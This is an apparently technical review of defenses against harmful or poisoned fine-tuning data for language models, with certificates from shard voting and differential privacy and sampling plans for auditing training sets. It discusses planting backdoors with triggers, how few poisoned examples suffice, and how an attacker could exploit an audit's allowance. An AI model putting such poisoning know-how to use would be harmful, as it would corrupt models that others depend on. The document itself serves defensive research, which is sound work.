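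The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behavior but tries to make the model useless for everything else. CTRAP, for example, simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary questions with a fixed error token. This might discourage someone who steals the model, but it would be a poor choice for a fine-tuning service, where an honest customer whose data accidentally includes a few violations could end up with a broken model.

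Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defenses share a weakness. Each prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a shift of a certain size or a short simulated run, and nothing maintains the protection once somebody else controls the training. They tested six of the defenses on four open-weight models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three epochs (3,375 steps), and a judge scored the usefulness of the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

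All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start. The average increase was 0.372, and the smallest was 0.022. With Vaccine on Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393. On Llama-3.1 at that rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

Some results were better. With VAA, a method that gives extra weight to the refusals that harmful training most easily erases, Zephyr's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But the defended model started with an accuracy of only 42.5% on general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness with VAA peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. Harmfulness may have fallen only because the model had stopped working.

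The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of longer training from the effect of more harmful data. During the first epoch, each step added eight new harmful examples. Harmfulness rose during that epoch in most defended runs, so the number of examples could explain much of the rise. Each combination was also run only once. Still, the claim that these defenses mostly delay harm fits the earlier results for Booster, whose protection weakened sharply as fine-tuning got longer.

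### Can a provider simply stop in time?

A fine-tuning service can reply that this doesn't apply to it, because it decides when training ends. If harm stays within the margin for the planned number of steps, it doesn't matter that the defense would fail later. Zloczower and colleagues set this case aside and consider only what a developer can do before release. That excludes the weights that Antibody gives training examples during fine-tuning.

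The reply is sound for a single run with a fixed recipe. Entesari and Fazlyab's sweep lasted 2,000 steps, and a provider that used the same model, data and settings could reasonably rely on what happened within those steps. But providers rarely fix the number of steps directly. They usually fix the number of epochs, or let the customer choose it, so a file five times as large leads to a run five times as long. A real limit on steps would leave models undertrained when customers have large files.

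The limit would also have to cover the learning rate, because 2,000 steps at ten times the rate can move the model about as far as 20,000 steps at the original rate. If customers can fine-tune the same model repeatedly, the total amount of training matters more than the length of any single run, because a customer could stay under the limit in each run and still far exceed it overall.

It is also unclear how quickly a defense would erode on mostly clean data. The attacks in *A Few Steps Further* showed the model only harmful examples, 27,000 of them counting repeats. A run of the same length with 1% contamination would show it 270, a number the attack reached after 34 steps, while the learning rate was still warming up. These experiments don't show whether the clean data would slow the damage, reverse part of it, or carry the model out of the protected region by itself.

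A developer's own post-training is even further from the case the reply describes. It often has several stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced, so there may be no single fixed budget at which to measure tolerance. None of the four studies tests such a sequence.

A provider can at least check how close its planned run is to failure by training on a contaminated test set for twice the planned number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues cite a similar recommendation from research on adversarial attacks, where evaluators are advised to confirm that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't make the attack more successful. If harm stayed low at the planned end but rose soon afterwards, a slightly larger file or a different learning rate could be enough to make a tolerated dataset harmful.

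## Defenses with a proven bound on poisoned examples

No experiment can cover every dataset an attacker might build, although running a test for twice the planned number of steps can expose a fragile defense. For a few training methods, there is a mathematical proof that an attacker must alter at least a certain number of training examples to change a model's answer. In the strongest result for language models, that number is 249 of 50,000 for a typical answer. This protection required 500 models, and it makes bad answers as hard to change as good ones.

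A certificate is a proof that no set of up to $k$ altered training examples can change a given output. A measured tolerance applies only to the harmful examples tested.

### Voting across shards

Most of these certificates use a method now often called shard-and-aggregate training, which Levine and Feizi introduced for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020).

1. Split the training data into shards that don't overlap.
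2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give every model the same input, and return the answer that gets the most votes.

Each training example belongs to one shard, so adding or removing it can change only one vote. Suppose 100 shards vote 70 to 30 to refuse a request. Turning one refusal into compliance narrows the lead by two. After 19 such changes, refusal still leads 51 to 49. A twentieth produces a tie. If ties go against the current winner, a vote of $n_1$ to $n_2$ is therefore safe against

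$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof assumes the worst, that a single altered example gives the attacker full control of a shard's vote. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may enter another. The 19 changes therefore cover only nine rewritten examples.

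The proof also requires that each example's shard depend only on the example itself. If the provider assigned examples to shards by their position in the file, inserting one at the top could move all the others to different shards. Training must also be deterministic, with a fixed order and random seed, or votes could change even when the data doesn't.

The certificate holds even if the dataset already contains planted examples. Suppose there are 15 that nobody has found, and the models vote 70 to 30 to refuse. Removing those 15 is within the 19 changes the certificate covers, so models trained on the clean data would also have refused.

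This guarantee covers only one prompt. On another prompt the vote might be 52 to 48, which is safe against a single change. A provider can't certify in advance the prompts it hasn't thought of, including those with a backdoor trigger. But it can count the votes on each prompt as it arrives and withhold any answer with a narrow lead.

### How many shards the data allows

Even when the vote is unanimous, the number of certified changes is less than half the number of shards. If each shard holds $q$ examples, the certified share of the dataset is therefore below $1/(2q)$, or 0.5% for shards of 100. Smaller shards raise this limit, but the models trained on them learn less.

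Shards can be smaller when the task is easier. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against over 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that a similar limit applies to every defense. If the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, the conjecture is that no defense on a set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with $N/n$ poisoned examples in the set, a random draw of $n$ examples would contain one poisoned example on average. The paper proves the conjecture for several simple classification problems. If it holds generally, shard voting is already close to the best possible defense, and the way to improve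 it is to find models that learn from less data.

Fine-tuning starts from an already capable model, so small shards may be enough. With 100 examples per shard, a set of 100,000 makes 1,000 shards, which can certify against up to 499 changes. A customer's file of 1,000 examples makes only ten shards, which can certify against at most four. At a fixed shard size, this maximum grows with the set, whereas Souly and colleagues found that under ordinary training, planting a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however large the set is.

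Assuming that one example controls a whole shard is probably far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each shard's model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, their median certificate with ten shards covered up to 26.5% more label changes than the older method's did with 1,000. But their exact calculation covers only changed labels and treats the networks as infinitely wide, so it doesn't yet help with language models.

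### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and a change to an early token affects everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) handles this by having the shards vote on each token and then continue from the winning token. The certified count for a passage is the lowest count for any token in it.

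These defenses certify stability, meaning that the generated text can't change at all, and validity, meaning that an attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee, because most changes of wording are harmless.

Suppose 100 shards vote on the first word of an answer, with 40 votes for "I", 35 for "Sorry", 20 for "As" and 5 for "Sure". Three changed votes can replace "I" with "Sorry", so stability holds against only two changes. To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both leaders. After 21 changes, "Sure" has 26 votes and one of the leaders still has at least 27, so validity holds against 21 changes.

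The formula that Ghitu and Wicker print for this count appears to include the votes the harmful word already had. For example, if a harmful word trails 60 to 40, changing 11 votes makes it win, but the formula gives 50. If their code uses this formula, their counts are too high wherever some shards already favor the harmful output, though the error would hardly matter when the shards are nearly unanimous.

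### Certified counts and their cost

The largest test used 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided these into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The certificates cover validity, and every other valid tool call counts as harmful.

| Training | Median number of changes needed | Correct tool chosen | Time per answer on one GPU |
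|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Not applicable | 40% | 0.3 seconds |
| LoRA on all layers | 249 (0.5%) | 67% | 150 seconds |
| LoRA on the last three layers | 163 (0.33%) | 54% | About 25 seconds |

The median of 249 is about the most that 500 shards allow. Running all 500 models in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but only with enough hardware. The comparison also doesn't include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

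A second test is closer to a developer's own post-training. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, on Anthropic's public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. With 20 shards, the certificates could cover at most nine changes. Even with the best voting method, answers from three small models were stable for an average of about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine changes. The validity guarantee, that an attacker cannot induce a specific unsafe answer, lasted longer, averaging 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

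Ghitu and Wicker conclude that SFT is substantially more secure and stable than DPO. Their experiments don't establish this, because the two tests used different tasks and different numbers of shards. With those shard counts, the SFT test could certify at most 249 changes and the DPO test at most nine, whatever the training method. Models are also more likely to agree when choosing one of 150 tools than when wording a conversation.

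In tests, shard voting also made an actual backdoor less effective. The backdoor made models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" The three most successful attacks worked 40% to 49% of the time on a single model and less than 6% of the time on the 20-shard ensemble. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons.

This result is measured, not certified, because the team poisoned about 10% of the data and every shard presumably contained poisoned examples. Voting may not be the only reason for the improvement. Each shard's model trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000, so the backdoor had much less time to form in the shard models. Testing one shard's model alone would separate the effect of voting from the effect of shorter training.

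### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model, usually by adding random noise during training. It was designed to protect personal data, but the same limit applies to poisoned examples. With a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply this step $k$ times to get

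$$P(\text{outcome} \mid k \text{ altered examples}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{clean data})$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten altered examples can raise the probability of a harmful answer from 1% after clean training to at most 2.7%. Seventeen is the largest number that keeps the increase within a five-point margin, with a bound of 5.5%. For 50, the formula gives 148%, which is above 100% and so places no limit on the probability.

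Ma and colleagues prove the same limit for averages, so it applies to the expected harmful score over a whole set of prompts, and a provider doesn't need a separate certificate for each prompt. But the expectation is over the random noise in training, so the harmful score of the model a provider releases could exceed the bound.

Differentially private fine-tuning is practical for language models. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which careful tuning and methods such as LoRA kept performance competitive. However, $\varepsilon$ can be too large to give a useful bound. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2026) used $\varepsilon = 8$ to train a Llama model privately for comparison with its own method. That value allows one altered example to multiply a probability by almost 3,000, so for an outcome that starts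 at 1%, the simple bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, also gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small extra probability $\delta$ on top of the factor $e^\varepsilon$. According to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), this extra term grows with $k$ altered records to

$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

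With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $16\delta$ for ten records and $1{,}400\delta$ for 50.

More exact calculations can certify robustness to more altered examples from the same training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tracks the whole trade-off between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and can also allow for small changes to the test input. The tests cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the provider has to train many models to estimate the probabilities. The paper also reports that an earlier published analysis overlooked how the effect on each training step grows with the number of altered examples. An auditor should therefore have someone check the proof as well as the number of altered examples it certifies.

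Actual attacks may achieve less than the bounds allow. Ma and colleagues attacked simple private models and succeeded once they could alter enough examples, but their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit.

### Learning only from comparisons

Labiad and colleagues limit the data's influence in another way, with a method called BBoxER that never computes a gradient. BBoxER tries a small change to the model, checks whether the changed model does better on the whole training set, and keeps only the result of that comparison. After $b$ two-way comparisons, the data has influenced the model only through $b$ yes-or-no answers.

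One altered example among thousands rarely changes which model wins. For a set of $s$ examples, $m$ of them corrupted, Labiad and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{final model changes}) \le \frac{b\,(2m+1)}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}$$

when each comparison is a majority vote over independent examples. Their main experiments used the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and often 150 comparisons. With those numbers and one corrupted example, the bound is about 2.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so this rules out nothing. For ten corrupted examples, bringing the bound down to 5% would take about 630 million training examples. The method may suit a company that collects simple preferences from a vast number of users, but the theorem offers no protection for an ordinary fine-tuning file.

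BBoxER also learned slowly. It raised a Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.15 points after 150 comparisons and 3.87 points after 1,200, while five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 7.88 points. The main experiments measured learning and resistance to privacy attacks, so they don't show how well the method resists real poisoning.

### Certified answers can still be wrong

A shard certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, whether or not it is good. If the models trained on 90 of 100 shards flatter the user and the other ten don't, the flattery is certified against 39 changes. Common violations can produce this result. If 1% of the 50,000 tool examples were faulty, each shard of 100 examples would contain one on average. The 500 faulty examples would be about twice as many as the certificates could cover, and if the faults were alike, the models might all learn the same mistake.

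Violations concentrated in one source are easier to contain. A provider could put all of an annotator's examples in the same shard, so that one careless annotator affects only that shard, however many examples they wrote. The certified bound would then be on the number of bad annotators instead of bad examples. Differential privacy has a similar version that limits the effect of everything one user contributes. Both depend on reliable records of who wrote what, since an attacker with 50 accounts would count as 50 people.

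These certificates also do not cover anything that happened before the provider split the data. Every shard's model starts from the same weights, so a backdoor already in those weights would reach every model, and they could all vote for the attacker's output.

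## Whether a defense can justify a nonzero audit threshold

A certificate or a measured tolerance gives the number of violations a training run can tolerate. To use it, an auditor must know how many violations the dataset contains, and a sample can only show that the number is probably below some limit. Every audit by sampling therefore accepts some unseen violations, and a strong enough defense could justify accepting more. The defenses tested so far don't yet justify accepting more across the range of violations an auditor looks for. Even a much better defense would be a poor reason to keep a violation that a reviewer has already found.

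### Three decisions behind one threshold

An audit threshold sounds like a single number, but the auditor has three things to decide:

- whether a violation that a reviewer has found may stay in the set
- how many unseen violations may remain
- how many violations a sample may contain before the auditor rejects the set

An auditor could remove every violation found, accept up to 49 unseen ones, and reject any set whose sample contains even one. The threshold could correctly be described as zero for violations found or 49 for unseen violations.

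A defense directly affects only the limit on unseen violations. The limit for the sample is calculated from that limit, and the decision about known violations depends mostly on how much effort it takes to remove them.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a set of $N$ examples contains $K$ violations, and the auditor reads $n$ examples drawn at random, none of them twice. The chance that the sample contains no violations is

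$$P(0) = \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n} \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

A zero-acceptance plan passes the set only if the sample contains no violations. The auditor chooses the sample size $n$ so that a set with the critical count of $k^*$ violations would pass at most 5% of the time.

For a set of 10,000 examples and a critical count of 50, the formula gives $n = 581$. The count of 50 is the low end of the range in which a planted backdoor reached 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo. If 581 random examples contain no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the set contains fewer than 50. If a provider received 1,000 sets with 50 violations each, about 50 of those sets would pass, so the 95% is not the share of passing sets that are safe.

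A simpler calculation treats every draw as independent. To show that the violation rate is below $\varepsilon$ with error probability $\delta$, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\left(1/(1-\varepsilon)\right)}$$

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes this as the exact form of the rule of three, $n \approx 3/\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence. For a rate of 0.5%, the exact form gives 598 and the rule of three gives 600. Both are slightly above 581 because they assume the auditor could read the same example twice.

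If the critical count stays at 50 violations, the auditor has to read about 5.8% of the set, whatever its size. For a set of 100,000 examples, that is about 5,800. If the auditor instead set the limit at 0.5% of the set, reading about 600 examples would be enough for a set of any size, but a set of 100,000 could then pass with almost 500 violations.

If the provider filters the data first, the sample should come from the data that passed the filter, because any violations the filter missed will be there. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* makes the same point about systems that pick relevant items out of a large pool.

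The calculation also holds when an attacker has planted the violations, as long as the attacker can't predict which examples the auditor will read. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples.

### Allowing a violation in the sample

A zero-acceptance plan rejects many sets that are well below the limit. If an auditor reads 581 examples from a set of 10,000 that contains ten violations, the set fails 45% of the time. The auditor may therefore want to allow one violation in the sample.

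The Clopper–Pearson bound shows what this costs. After finding $x$ violations in $n$ examples, the auditor looks for the highest violation rate that would still produce so few at least 5% of the time. This rate, $p_U$, solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

For a sample of 600, the bound is 0.5% with no violations, 0.8% with one and 1.0% with two. In a set of 10,000, one violation in the sample means the auditor can't rule out about 79 in total. (Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead. Its upper end for a clean sample is about $3.7/n$.)

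To allow one violation and still keep the limit at 50, the auditor has to read more examples, about 950 by the Clopper–Pearson method. Like the rule of three, this method does not account for the finite size of the set. The exact calculation for a set of 10,000 examples gives 913.

The auditor must choose the plan before reading any examples. Suppose an auditor starts with the zero-acceptance plan, finds one violation among the 581 examples, continues to 913, and passes the set because no more turn up. A set with 50 violations would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Resubmission creates a similar problem for a fine-tuning service. If a customer can resubmit a rejected file until it passes, and each audit draws a new sample, a file with 50 violations has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

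Some methods allow the auditor to stop at any time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the auditor looks at the results. The method divides the data into groups, assigns more reviews to those where errors are more likely or matter more, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. On 33,403 wildlife labels, it typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an older confidence sequence.

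Those counts don't apply to this problem, because two percentage points of a 10,000-example set is 200 examples, four times the critical count of 50. The grouping could still be useful for training data, where an auditor might read more of the examples from a new contractor or on a medical topic.

### What a defense would save, and what a wrong claim would cost

If a defense raised the critical count from 50 to 500, the auditor would need to read only 59 examples instead of 581. The table gives the chance that a set of 10,000 examples passes under each plan.

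| Violations in the set | 581 read, none allowed | 913 read, one allowed | 59 read, none allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 55% | 77% | 94% |
| 20 | 30% | 44% | 89% |
| 50 | 5% | 5% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.2% | Below 0.1% | 55% |
| 500 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 5% |

If the defense doesn't work and the critical count is still 50, a set with 50 violations passes the smaller audit 74% of the time, and a set with twice that many still passes more than half the time. The audit would not reveal the mistake, because a clean sample of 59 looks the same whether the tolerance claim is true or false.

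The smaller sample saves a modest amount of time by comparison, about 17 hours if each example takes two minutes to read. For a set of 100,000 examples, it saves about 170 hours, so relying on a defense becomes more tempting as the set grows.

The assumed count of 50 may be too high. At a high learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor, and a set with 20 violations passes the 581-example audit 30% of the time. The auditor would have to read about 1,390 examples to rule out 20 violations at the usual confidence. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviors take more examples to plant, so the right count for other attacks is unknown.

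### Mistakes by reviewers

These plans assume that a reviewer recognizes every violation in the sample. If the reviewer catches only a share $s$ of them, the chance of finding none becomes roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{s\,n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

At $s = 0.8$, the auditor needs about 730 examples instead of 581.

The auditor can estimate $s$ by adding known violations to the reviewers' queue, but this estimate is uncertain too. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted violations, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the required sample size to about 800.

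Even this correction assumes that reviewers miss violations at random. A reviewer who catches every dangerous instruction but never checks citations might catch 80% of violations overall but no invented sources, and reading more examples wouldn't reveal them. The auditor therefore needs a separate catch rate for each principle.

Language models are cheaper reviewers, but false alarms become a serious problem when violations are rare. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 automated judges on 1,785 answers from eight safety benchmarks. Their own system, also called CourtGuard, has one model argue that an answer breaks a written policy, another defend the answer, and a third decide. After they corrected some of the benchmark labels, the judge WildGuard caught 93.5% of the unsafe answers but also flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. The version of CourtGuard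 with the fewest false alarms caught 76.2% of the unsafe answers and flagged 3.0% of the safe ones.

At a false alarm rate of 3.0%, the judge would flag about 17 examples in a clean sample of 581, so a zero-acceptance plan that relied on it alone would reject almost every dataset. For a clean sample to pass even half the time, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. The rate may be lower on ordinary training data than on safety benchmarks, which contain many deliberately difficult answers, but a person still has to confirm the flags. The judge also catches only 76.2% of harmful examples, which raises the required sample to about 760.

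Human reviewers also disagree. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label answers produced by nine methods, most of them attacks meant to bypass a model's safety training. On average, all three agreed on 87.7% of the answers, but on only 64% for an attack that hides its purpose behind indirect clues. Ordinary training data should be easier to label, but if reviewers disagreed on even 1% of examples, whether a dataset met a 0.5% limit could depend on who settled the disagreements.

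Reviewers may disagree more about the type of violation than about whether one occurred. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded actions by AI agents, two people reviewed every record and a third settled disagreements. The review changed only five verdicts of safe or unsafe, but 64 labels for the source of the risk, 67 for the kind of failure and 34 for the harm it could cause. An auditor who wants different limits for different principles will have to use these less reliable labels.

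A second, blind review can help measure mistakes, but a small one leaves a lot of uncertainty. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, had reviewers recheck 90 of 1,400 labels without seeing the original decisions, and they changed two. After weighting for how the sample was chosen, the estimated error rate was 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels, which is already above a violation limit of 0.5%. Both errors came from one category, and the 65 rechecked labels from the other categories were all correct. Even if those 65 had been a simple random sample, they could only show that the error rate in those categories was below about 4.5%.

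### Mistakes in the harmful data itself

Label errors also affect the experiments that measure tolerance. Most of these experiments take their harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes judging harmlessness as complex and reports that annotators at first judged safety and ranked the answers in a single pass. After about two weeks, the project split the work into two stages, which helped improve the results.

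Suleymanov and colleagues relabeled 14.67% of the BeaverTails answers they sampled. They reviewed answers where CourtGuard's label differed from the original, and changed a label only when three people all agreed with CourtGuard's. The percentage matches 22 of the 150 answers listed in their appendix, but the main text gives the sample as 180.

The accuracy scores suggest that most of these changes were from unsafe to safe. ShieldGemma 9B, a judge that rarely flagged anything in BeaverTails, went from 18% to 33% accuracy after the relabeling. Its answers hadn't changed, so many of the examples it had passed must have been relabeled as safe.

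If the same holds for the rest of BeaverTails, an experiment with 50 "harmful" examples might contain only about 43 that this team would call violations, and published tolerances would be slightly too high. The size of the correction is uncertain, because a sample of 150 is consistent with the team changing about 9% to 21% of "harmful" labels. The team also didn't look for errors where CourtGuard agreed with the original label, and it stresses that many label changes reflect different policies rather than mistakes. An error of this size matters much less than the choice of learning rate.

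Safety labels can miss violations too. In JailJudge, another benchmark, the team found an answer labeled safe that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes. An audit against written principles should catch that kind of answer, but a classifier trained on such labels could learn to accept it.

### The case for accepting some violations

The best argument for a nonzero threshold is that nobody can verify a threshold of zero by sampling. To be 95% confident that a set of 10,000 examples contains no violations, an auditor would have to read 9,500 of them and recognize every violation. Even reading the whole set isn't enough if the reviewer misses some. If the set had 50 violations and the reviewer caught 80% of them, about ten would remain. A second reviewer who also caught 80%, and whose misses were independent of the first's, would reduce that to about two. An auditor therefore can't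 guarantee zero unseen violations, and it would be more honest to state a limit and a confidence level.

A provider that uses a filter to remove violations would also lose some harmless examples. At the 3.64% false alarm rate measured for one moderation model, a filter would remove about 360 harmless examples from a set of 10,000. It would probably remove medical, legal and security questions more often than others, because they are more likely to look dangerous. This could remove the examples that teach the model to answer such questions well.

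Some violations probably matter less than others, too. Lin and colleagues give an example from conservation, where landowners can earn money for wildlife on their land. Labeling cattle as lions can greatly inflate a site's measured diversity, while confusing two common species hardly changes it. In their Kenyan data, wrong labels inflated the diversity score by 65%. Their method can therefore weight each kind of error separately. An auditor could do the same by counting instructions for a weapon as 1 and an overconfident sentence as 0.01.

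Choosing the weights is difficult because an auditor has no formula for turning violations into harm, like the one Lin and colleagues have for turning labels into a score. Intuition can be misleading, since subtly wrong health advice made models misaligned at a much smaller share of the data than insecure code did. Until someone measures the effect of a particular fault, the auditor has little basis for giving it a low weight.

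A threshold of zero wouldn't guarantee a safe model either. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on data that breaks no rules can also weaken refusals. The provider has to test the finished model in any case, so an auditor might reasonably put less effort into searching for the last few violations and more into those tests.

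### The case against

An attacker can exploit any allowance for violations. If a provider accepts up to 49 unseen violations, the attacker can plant 20 and hope the audit sample misses them. The attacker would choose those 20 to work together, probably with a shared trigger, so they could do far more damage than 20 accidental errors. A tolerance measured on unrelated harmful answers therefore doesn't apply to them.

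The defenses are also untested on most written principles, such as citing real sources or disagreeing with users who are wrong. Researchers have tested them mainly on refusals of harmful requests. For other principles, the critical count under a defense is unknown, so the auditor has no reason to assume that the defense raises it.

Once someone has found a violation, they can delete it with almost no loss, because removing one example from 10,000 can hardly affect what the model learns about its task. If the question is worth keeping, they can rewrite the answer instead. In one test of self-generated safety data, correcting the unsafe answers worked much better than deleting them.

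One violation in a random sample of 581 suggests about 17 in the full set of 10,000, so deleting it and passing the set would leave about 16 others. The auditor should find out where the example came from, check every example with the same source, topic or format, and then draw a new sample under a plan that accounts for the repeated test.

The case for a nonzero threshold concerns violations that nobody has found, and it is convincing because some limit above zero is unavoidable. The case against is strongest for violations that have been found, and I find it convincing there, so the two arguments conflict little. The main disagreement is over whether a defense should raise the limit on unseen violations. Raising it would mainly reduce the amount of reading, but if that were a mistake, most sets at the true critical count would pass. A provider should therefore demand strong evidence before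 raising the limit.

### What a defense would have to show

A defense that meets the following conditions could justify a higher limit on unseen violations:

- Its designers or the provider have tested it below 1% contamination, at several counts around the proposed limit, along with a run on clean data.
- The test used the kinds of violations the audit is meant to find, including planted ones with a trigger.
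- The model, task, dataset size, learning rate and number of steps match the planned run.
- The result holds across several random seeds.
- The proposed limit is well below the highest count that passed.

A defense that copes with 10% harmful data may still need testing below 1%. The lower test may be unnecessary if the examples are overtly harmful and the defense treats each one separately. But a defense that reacts to the average risk of a batch could miss a single violation among many harmless examples, and a model can learn a triggered behavior from a tiny percentage of the data. Testing a low percentage in a large dataset also checks whether the defense holds over a longer training run.

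Matching the recipe is especially a problem for developers who use reinforcement learning, because most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) show that a small share of the data can detectably change a model trained with reinforcement learning too. In 1% of the training data, they rewarded a stylistic quirk, such as a short run of emojis, when a document contained a hidden marker. On a question-answering task, their test identified 67% of the models trained on the marked documents, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The effect was weak, and the test measured a change in style, not harm, but the result means a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning will cancel out the influence of 1% of the data.

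The number of seeds matters more than it might seem. Suppose some share $q$ of training runs would end outside the safety margin. If $s$ runs all stay inside it, the zero-acceptance formula gives an upper limit on $q$ of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/s}$$

If every run passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. Several of the tolerance experiments averaged three runs, and three passes alone can't rule out that most runs would fail. The scores contain more information than a pass or a fail, since three scores far inside the margin are much more reassuring than three that barely pass.

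The more the planned run could differ from the test, the further the limit should be below the tested count. A higher learning rate cut the number of examples needed for the backdoor by a factor of 4.5, so dividing the tested count by five would cover a difference of that size. By this rule, Antibody's tested count of 250 harmful examples would support a limit of 50, which is no higher than the count assumed above for a model with no defense.

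### How the defenses measure up

The table compares the four families of training-time defenses and the certified methods against these conditions. The second column gives the lowest contamination in the tests described earlier.

| Family | Lowest contamination tested | Violations tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data mixed into fine-tuning | 5% (50 examples) | Harmful answers, "obedient agent" examples, bad advice | Nothing below 5% |
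| Penalties and constraints | 1% (count not reported) | Harmful answers, "obedient agent" examples, backdoors | No clean run in the 1% test |
| Alignment that anticipates attacks | 5% (50 examples) | Harmful answers | Results vary with the model, data and length of the run |
| Repair after fine-tuning | 5% (50 examples) | Harmful answers, backdoors | Conflicting results for the same method |
| Voting across shards | Proof covers about 0.5% | Any altered example | Needs many models and can't correct common faults |

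Among the methods that mix in safety data, the Bayesian Data Scheduler has the best results, and a few overtly harmful examples are unlikely to defeat it. An auditor could reasonably treat it as extra protection against dangerous instructions, but it doesn't justify accepting more invented sources or hidden triggers.

Adaptive regularization is the only defense tested across a range of harmful-data fractions that goes down to 1%. Its attack success rates are low, but without a clean run or the size of the fine-tuning set, an auditor can't use them to set an allowable number of harmful examples. SafeGrad has clearer results from 5% to 25%, but it protects only against the kinds of harm in its safety examples.

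Antibody held harm almost level on Llama-2-7B, but not on newer models trained on more harmful data, so a provider would have to measure the tolerance again with its own model and recipe.

Repair is a good second line of defense, because the provider can test the repaired model before release. But it does little to justify a higher threshold, because the final test is likely to miss the same hidden triggers and untested principles that a sample can miss.

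Voting across shards comes closest to meeting the conditions, because its certificate covers every possible kind of altered example. In the tool-choice experiment, a typical answer was safe against about 250 changes in a set of 50,000. If an auditor sampled about 600 examples from that set and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 250 remain. The certificate would imply that removing them all wouldn't change the typical answer. But half of the answers are certified against fewer changes, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for open conversation.

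A developer auditing its own post-training data has even less reason to rely on these defenses, because most of the evidence comes from simulated customer uploads and many of the defenses need a trusted aligned model. But the developer has more freedom to trace, correct or replace the data.

A fine-tuning service can turn all this into a rule for accepting uploads. Guan and colleagues note that services such as OpenAI's might refuse to train on a harmful dataset. To base that refusal on an audit threshold, the provider has to decide how many undetected violations it will accept, how many examples it will read, and what happens when a customer resubmits a rejected file. It also has to estimate how often its reviewers miss a violation. If the provider publishes these numbers, customers and outside auditors can check them. An attacker would also learn how many examples to plant, so the limit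 has to be low enough to be safe even when the attacker knows it.
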